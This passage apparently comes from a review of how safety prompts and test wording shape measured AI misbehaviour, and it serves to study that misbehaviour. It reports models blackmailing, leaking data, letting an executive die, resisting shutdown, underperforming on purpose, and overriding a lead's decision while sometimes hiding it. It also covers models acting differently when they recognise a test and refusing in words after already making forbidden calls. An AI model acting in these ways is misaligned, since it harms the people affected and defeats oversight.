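A model's written answer is a poor guide to what it has done. Even with the safety instruction, 219 interactions ended in a refusal after the model had already attempted the forbidden call. With the tool-encouraging prompt, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with such a call. In some of these cases the model may have read the data and then withheld it, but in a real system it would already have retrieved the records. A developer who tests a safety instruction by counting refusals could wrongly conclude that it works.

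### Telling a model not to blackmail anyone

An instruction can forbid a specific act and still fail to prevent it. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models as an email agent at a fictional company, with orders to serve American interests. The agent learned that an executive with different aims was about to replace it and was having an affair. In another scenario, the agent could leak defence blueprints to a rival company.

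The researchers then added three prohibitions to the system prompt. One was "Do not spread non-business personal affairs or use them as leverage." The others forbade endangering people and disclosing confidential information outside the company. With these in place, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell by about three-fifths, from 96% to 37%, and its rate of leaking fell by less than a quarter, from 96% to 75%. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so both reductions are far too large to be due to chance.

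The rates do not show what Claude would do at work, because the researchers had closed off the harmless options and revised the scenarios to make two Claude models more likely to cause harm. Comparing the rates with and without the prohibitions is still informative, because the scenario was otherwise the same. But the published comparison covers only one model.

*From 8B to Frontier*, a post from May 2026 on the forum LessWrong, extended the test to 22 models from nine developers. These are some of the blackmail rates, each from 100 runs:

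| Model | No instruction | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| Three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6) and two GPT models (5.4 and 5.5) | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The instruction nearly eliminated blackmail by GPT-4.1 but had no effect on DeepSeek Chat. The four DeepSeek models differ from each other almost as much as models from different companies do.

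The effect also depended on the type of harm. On V4 Pro, the instruction lowered leaking from 54% to 12%. In a third scenario, where the agent could cancel an emergency call and let the executive die, it lowered the rate from 91% to between 10% and 13%. According to the post, the instruction added "do not jeopardize human safety". If that was all it said, it plainly forbade letting someone die but forbade blackmail only by implication. That might explain why blackmail fell less, but not why leaking fell so much.

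A prompt can also tell a model about the consequences of its actions. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 71% of runs when told that a compliance team would review its actions, and in about 95% when told that nobody would. The rates for DeepSeek V3.2 were 94% and 98%. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) instead told models the probability of an audit, and harmful acts fell by 18 to 49 points on three leading models. On GPT-4.1 at least, a plain prohibition reduced blackmail far more than the prospect of a review did.

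### What a rate of zero means

The newest GPT and Claude models in the May 2026 test almost never blackmailed anyone, even when told that all strategies were acceptable. That left little room for a safety instruction to improve their behavior, so the test can't show whether these models would need one in other situations.

Training is one reason for the low rates. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, write that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But Anthropic warns that training on situations close to a test can suppress the behaviour there without generalising well to other situations. Recognising the test may also lower the rates, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in its replies.

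Lynch and colleagues searched for new scenarios that would produce failures and found some. In one, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment, and the project lead told it the decision was final. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% for blackmail under every instruction, stopped or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, but the result shows that a model can refrain from blackmail even when permitted to do it, and still override a clear decision in another setting.

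### Prompts that ask for care, and prompts that ask for the opposite

If an instruction can make a model safer, an opposite instruction may make it more dangerous. HumaneBench, a test from the open-source project Building Humane Technology, measures both effects. It contains 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight, and scores the answers from −1 to 1 on eight principles, including respect for the user's attention.

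Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* (2025) found that all 14 models improved, by an average of 17%, when the prompt asked them to follow humane principles. When the prompt went against those principles, 10 of the models went from helpful to actively harmful, and only three kept to the principles. The news site ForkLog reports a later count of 15 models, in which the average gain was 16% and 10 models turned harmful when told to ignore human interests. The four that held up were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

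The average gain is hard to interpret. If it is relative, a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 would count as 17%, although it covers only a twentieth of the scale. Some improvement was also to be expected, because the helpful prompt instructed models to follow the same principles used in the scoring. Still, every model improved, which is notable because offers of a tip and polite openings have often helped one model and hurt another.

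The drop under the opposite prompt may occur because a model that readily follows a request for care also readily follows a request for carelessness. DeepSeek V4 Pro's leaking rate in the May 2026 test fits this pattern. It was 12% with the safety instruction, 100% when the prompt said that all strategies were acceptable, and 54% with neither instruction. When a model responds strongly to a safety instruction, a developer can make it safer with one sentence, but a careless sentence elsewhere in the system prompt can undo the improvement.

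### An instruction that is present only in training

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent a model from learning bad behaviour during fine-tuning, which is further training on a set of examples. If the examples contain code written only to pass a visible test, the model learns to cheat as well as to write code. Developers therefore add a line to each training prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". After training, they use ordinary prompts without that line.

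There is a plausible explanation for why asking for cheating during training can prevent it later. Training changes a model more when it gave the example answers a low probability. Suppose the model gives a cheating answer a probability of 1% after an ordinary prompt and 50% after a prompt that asks for cheating. The training loss, −ln p, is 4.6 with the ordinary prompt and 0.7 with the request. Because the request already makes cheating much more likely, training puts less pressure on the model to cheat in general.

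Two teams published the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered ordinary requests in English, often still in capitals.

They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the malicious answers for three different sets of training examples, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The team reproduced the reduction on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

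Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested smaller open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mixtral families. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating on code, agreement with users' wrong answers, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and abusive replies. Even when every training example cheated, Qwen 2 models trained with two of the four inoculation prompts wrote correct code more often than before training.

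Both teams compared their prompts with added text that had a different meaning, a control that most tests of folk claims lack. Tan and colleagues found that telling the model that its code "often has a subtle error of some sort" prevented emergent misalignment, while a similar prompt that mentioned only writing code did not. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", worked much worse than requests to cheat. The effect therefore depended on the meaning of the added text, not just its presence.

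The exact wording mattered too. In the test of agreement with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, prompts that mentioned malice almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while prompts that mentioned only being evil reduced it somewhat less.

Wichers and colleagues suggest testing candidate prompts on the model before training and picking the one that brings out the bad behaviour most strongly. In four settings, how strongly a prompt did this correlated with how well it worked in training (0.57 to 0.90). But a prompt picked this way is chosen for a particular model. The method failed on the Qwen 2 model used for coding, where no candidate brought out any cheating, although some worked well in training.

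*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) later reported the same difficulty. Its inoculation prompts often failed to bring out the bad behaviour in models about to be trained on harmful examples, possibly because the models refused. The researchers generated 10 rephrasings of one prompt and kept the strongest, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

The method has worked on several families of models, but a sentence that works on one may not work on another. The method also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to follow requests for the bad behaviour after training. Preliminary experiments suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. Tan and colleagues could still bring out malicious answers with some system prompts after training, so the training had not removed the trait.

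### What a developer can claim, and for how long

A developer who runs a test like Cartagena and Teixeira's can claim that a particular paragraph in a particular system prompt reduced certain forbidden actions on one version of a model. If the test covers several models from different developers, the developer can also claim an average effect across them. The sentence "Our agent is instructed not to disclose personal data" describes the prompt, and a reader should not take it to mean that the agent rarely discloses such data.

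A model that commits no harmful act in 100 independent runs could still have a true rate of harm as high as about 3%. At that rate, an agent that met the same situation 10,000 times would do harm about 300 times. For actions that must never happen, removing the permission in software is safer. When Cartagena and Teixeira used a program to block forbidden calls and strip out personal data, leaks under the neutral prompt fell by 6 to 31 points, although the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

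A safety instruction needs to be retested when the model changes, because the earlier test measured only how the old model responded to it. A developer who tested the instruction on DeepSeek V4 Flash and then switched to V4 Pro would have seen the blackmail rate rise from 10% to 64% with the same prompt. The rate could also rise if a hosting company updated the model without telling developers.

An 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful acts from 10% to 20% requires about 200 independent runs on each model, and more if the runs repeat a few scenarios. The test should cover each type of harm separately, since V4 Pro responded so differently to the same instruction in different scenarios. It should also include both legitimate tasks and runs without the instruction, because an instruction written for an older model may be unnecessary for its successor and may only make it refuse useful work.

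## Can a test with one wording show that a model is safe or unsafe?

Researchers also use prompts to measure safety by running a scenario many times and counting the harmful responses. The count depends on the wording, as a test score does, but an average is much less informative about harm than about accuracy.

Harm does not cancel out the way gains and losses in accuracy can. If a polite opening corrects ten of a model's answers and makes ten others wrong, the user is no worse off overall. But if a hospital's assistant leaks one patient's records, keeping a thousand other patients' records private does not undo the harm.

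An average also hides which prompts cause the failures. Suppose one model leaks data in 5% of runs under each of 20 system prompts, while another leaks in every run under one of those prompts and never under the other 19. Both models average 5%, but a company that uses the second model with the bad prompt will have a leak every time, and a test with any of the other 19 will find no leaks. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Evaluation Differential* that an average over two kinds of context cannot show whether a model behaves differently in them, however many runs it includes.

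### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model received every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Errors by the judge caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 that Qwen2.5-7B showed at temperature 0.

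A single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from all its runs combined 92.5% of the time. But a safety test should not look only for the usual verdict, because a model that usually refuses a request may still sometimes answer it. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, someone who sends the request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

Changing a word can also remove a refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) substituted words in harmful requests that Qwen3.5 models had refused. This removed about 20% of the refusals by the 2-billion-parameter model and 8% of those by the 27-billion-parameter model. But the share of the larger model's responses that a second judge rated as harmful rose by only 0.4 percentage points, so removing a refusal does not necessarily produce a harmful answer. Rewording can also change whether a model wrongly refuses a harmless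 request. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests such requests in groups of paraphrases, because a benchmark that scores each prompt separately cannot show whether a small rewording would change the decision.

Safety scores also depend on how the judge model's instructions are worded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 prompts that all defined harm the same way. Depending on the prompt, between 13.3% and 37.5% of the same DeepSeek V3 responses were judged harmful. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 3.2% to 5.2%. No people labelled the responses, so the study can't show which judge prompt was most accurate.

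Most of this instability seems to come from copyright requests. They made up a quarter of Zhang's test, and their harm rate changed by 39.6 points between judge prompts, while no other category's changed by more than 5.4. Larsen also found copyright requests by far the least stable, with 89% of them below the study's stability threshold. Whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful is debatable, so inconsistent model responses and judge ratings are unsurprising.

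Rare harms are also difficult to count consistently. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.11% of harmful requests by one judge's count and 1.12% by another's. A company expecting a million such requests would plan for about 1,100 harmful responses at the first rate and 11,200 at the second.

### The dispute over shutdown

The best-known argument about the wording of a safety test concerns experiments by Palisade Research in which thirteen models worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, according to the summary in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

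The models may have resisted shutdown to preserve themselves, or because the prompt didn't specify whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. If unclear priorities were the cause, clearer instructions should lower the rate of resistance, and they did. With an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that Grok should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the prompt stated that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

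In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reported a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version:

| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown might come, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
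| No precedence rule, but shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

The team counted any response except immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless ones, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini resisted in the other 93% of runs. The two prompts with the precedence rule also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in more than 500 runs. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication, found that o4-mini resisted in 15 of 100 runs with one of Palisade's prompts and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's. Palisade had found resistance in 23.4% of runs with the same model and the same Palisade prompt, a difference that could be due to chance.

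These results are strong evidence against a survival drive that overrides clear instructions, but they do not show which part of the clarification worked. Google DeepMind's revised prompt set the priority and also told the model which command to use, because some runs had failed when Gemini tried to comply by doing nothing. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well, even when Google DeepMind tried them in its version of the experiment. Instructions that seem equally clear to a reader can therefore produce different rates of compliance.

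A critic replying to Google DeepMind's post argued that the drop to zero doesn't show that the instructions were ambiguous. A model could still reason that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, but give more weight to an explicit order. On this view, adding a sentence about shutdown prevents only resistance to shutdown, and the same reasoning could lead to other harms that nobody thought to forbid. Another reply pointed out that the 84% version was hardly ambiguous, because it told the model in advance to allow a shutdown.

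The researchers answered that Gemini often treated the situation as a puzzle. In 89% of the failed runs in the 84% version, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. They also argued that a model is much easier to control if a rule in the prompt reliably takes priority over its task. But a defender of the analysis conceded that a general rule, such as telling the model that its real goal is to obey the user's intent, would probably not have been enough. The evidence so far supports only specific rules, in one setting.

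Thorstad adds that the task threatened no one, that the evidence comes from a single type of task, and that only Grok 4 kept resisting at a high rate after a plain instruction. Those are good reasons not to predict that future AI systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They are less reassuring to someone running an agent today, who would not know in advance which of several clear instructions would work. Google DeepMind regards the results as a sign of accident risk, in which unclear instructions cause unintended harm.

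Tests of deliberate underperformance have raised the same question. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied a test in which models learned that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would prevent their deployment. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. After changes meant to clarify what the user wanted, these rates fell to 4.2% and 0%. But one version also labelled the passage about consequences as something models should ignore, and another moved it to a list of past edits, so the lower rates may partly reflect a less prominent incentive.

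### What one failure can prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can do something. Estimating how often it does so also requires the number of attempts and a sample of situations like the ones the estimate is meant to cover. Palisade's results show that several models can fail to comply with a shutdown, but the rate of 88% to 95% applies only to the task and prompt tested.

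*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with people's intentions, often blurs this distinction. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers reported impressive moments, such as a chimp signing "water bird" when it saw a swan, but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically recorded a chimp's sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

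Some of the evidence on scheming has similar weaknesses. GPT-4 is widely reported to have hired and deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit, but these reports usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another experiment, models were instructed to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and they did. This shows that models can follow such an instruction, but not that they would underperform without one.

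Summerfield and colleagues also recommend controls that keep the structure of a test but remove the alarming story. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down might waver just as much when told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. This dessert test would keep the conflict and remove the shutdown, unlike Google DeepMind's last version, which did the reverse.

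Some researchers reply that anecdotes are reasonable evidence when the worry is the worst case. The paper on a well-known insider trading experiment, for example, described its single scenario as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would show that the player cheats.

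A test with one wording can show that a serious failure is possible. A bank deciding whether to let an AI agent trade unsupervised needs to know that, even if nobody knows the failure rate. But a single failure is weak evidence of a model's general tendencies, especially if the researchers searched hard for it. If a model fails on average once in 10,000 runs, a team that does 30,000 runs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Researchers who report a failure should therefore state how many prompts and runs they tried, including those that produced no failure.

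In *Gram* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs across 17 simulated work scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of runs, an average of 2.5% could come entirely from one scenario in which the models misbehaved in 42.5% of runs.

Wording also had a large effect within a single scenario. According to Google DeepMind's post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, removing one sentence about wiping the model's weights lowered the rate of sabotage in a budgeting task from 6.2% to 0.2%. In a reply to a question, one of the researchers argued that extreme sensitivity to such phrases is itself a form of misalignment because "Humanity will not succeed in avoiding all trigger phrases". The lower rate makes a persistent hidden goal less likely, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because users will sometimes write the sentence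 that causes the failure.

### What no failures can prove

If a prompt has a true failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, this gives 1.0%, so a model that never fails in 300 runs of one prompt could still fail about once in 100 runs of that prompt. This limit doesn't apply to any other wording.

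The same formula applies to wordings if the researcher samples them at random. If none of 20 wordings produces a failure, up to 14% of all wordings (1 − 0.05^(1/20)) could still produce one. Getting this limit below 5% takes 59 wordings, and below 1% takes 299.

Even the 14% assumes that a bad wording always reveals itself. A wording that fails in 5% of runs has a 46% chance of producing no failures in 15 runs. The table compares three ways to spend 300 runs. It shows the largest share of wordings that could be bad if the test finds no failures:

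| Design | Wordings that always fail | Wordings that fail in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 300 runs | 95% | 95% |
| 20 wordings, 15 runs each | 14% | 26% |
| 300 wordings, 1 run each | 1% | 20% |

Running many wordings once each gives the best protection in both columns. Repeated runs become useful after a wording fails, when the researcher wants to know how often it fails.

These limits depend on random sampling, which few safety tests use. The researcher has to define the population, such as all the system prompts that a company's customers use with a given product. Each prompt needs a known chance of selection, and the researcher has to draw the sample before seeing any results and keep every prompt drawn. Twenty paraphrases written by one person or one model are not a random sample. They are likely to share vocabulary and assumptions, so they may all fail to reveal the same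 problem.

Real conversations are a better source of test prompts. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI estimates how a new model will behave by having it respond to earlier conversations before release. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks found no attempts by GPT-6 Astra to get around a safeguard, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks were independent and each gave the model an opportunity to make such an attempt, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of attempts would be about 1 in 18,000.

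Results from a random sample of requests may not apply to a different product, which may attract different requests. That limit would apply to work like OpenAI's. Random sampling also cannot replace tests in which people deliberately try to make the model fail, because an attacker searching for the worst prompt may find one that is very rare in normal use.

### When a model recognises the test

All these limits assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap between the two the evaluation differential:

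ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D its rate in contexts like real use. Suppose that a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the developer's limit is 10%. If the model schemes 20 points less often in tests than in use, ED is −20 points and the real rate is 25%. More test runs would only measure the 5% more precisely.

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models judged whether transcripts came from tests. Four open models had AUROC scores between 0.78 and 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Summerfield and colleagues caution that classifying a transcript when asked differs from using that information during a task.

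Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar result from Anthropic, where suppressing internal activity related to test awareness increased misbehaviour. Gemini also usually behaved more safely when it recognised a test, but it sometimes misbehaved because it concluded that the test was of its ability to deceive.

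Models that recognize they are being tested often don't say so in their output, so counting only written mentions would miss some cases. Anthropic's tools for reading models' internal activity found signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems from a common coding test and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

Rewording a test does not help if the model can tell from the scenario that it is a test. Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail-type scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often identified them as tests. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, so Anthropic expected high awareness throughout. Some recognition may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests arise only in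 high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, which gives a model good reason to suspect a test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs too often mentioned that it was being tested.

### What system cards report

Recent system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, give considerable attention to whether models recognize tests. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions significantly more often than earlier models that it is being tested. The card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, describes awareness of tests as significant and "not always verbalized", and Anthropic added more detailed measurements of it.

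OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page announcing the model, reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the statement doesn't include the number of cases or wordings, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate. At 95% confidence, that limit would be about 6% after zero failures in 50 cases and 0.06% after zero in 5,000.

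Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." It said readers should consider the absence of failures alongside the findings on test awareness, which is the model's recognition that it is being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at high effort.

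Automated audit tools such as Petri and Gram vary the wording by generating many conversations from short descriptions of a scenario. This covers far more prompts than a researcher could write by hand, although the prompts are still not a random sample of real use. The summary of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes its audit result as a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour. To tell whether the change is general or comes from one kind of situation, a reader needs the rate for each scenario, the number of wordings and runs behind it, and the result for the worst wording.
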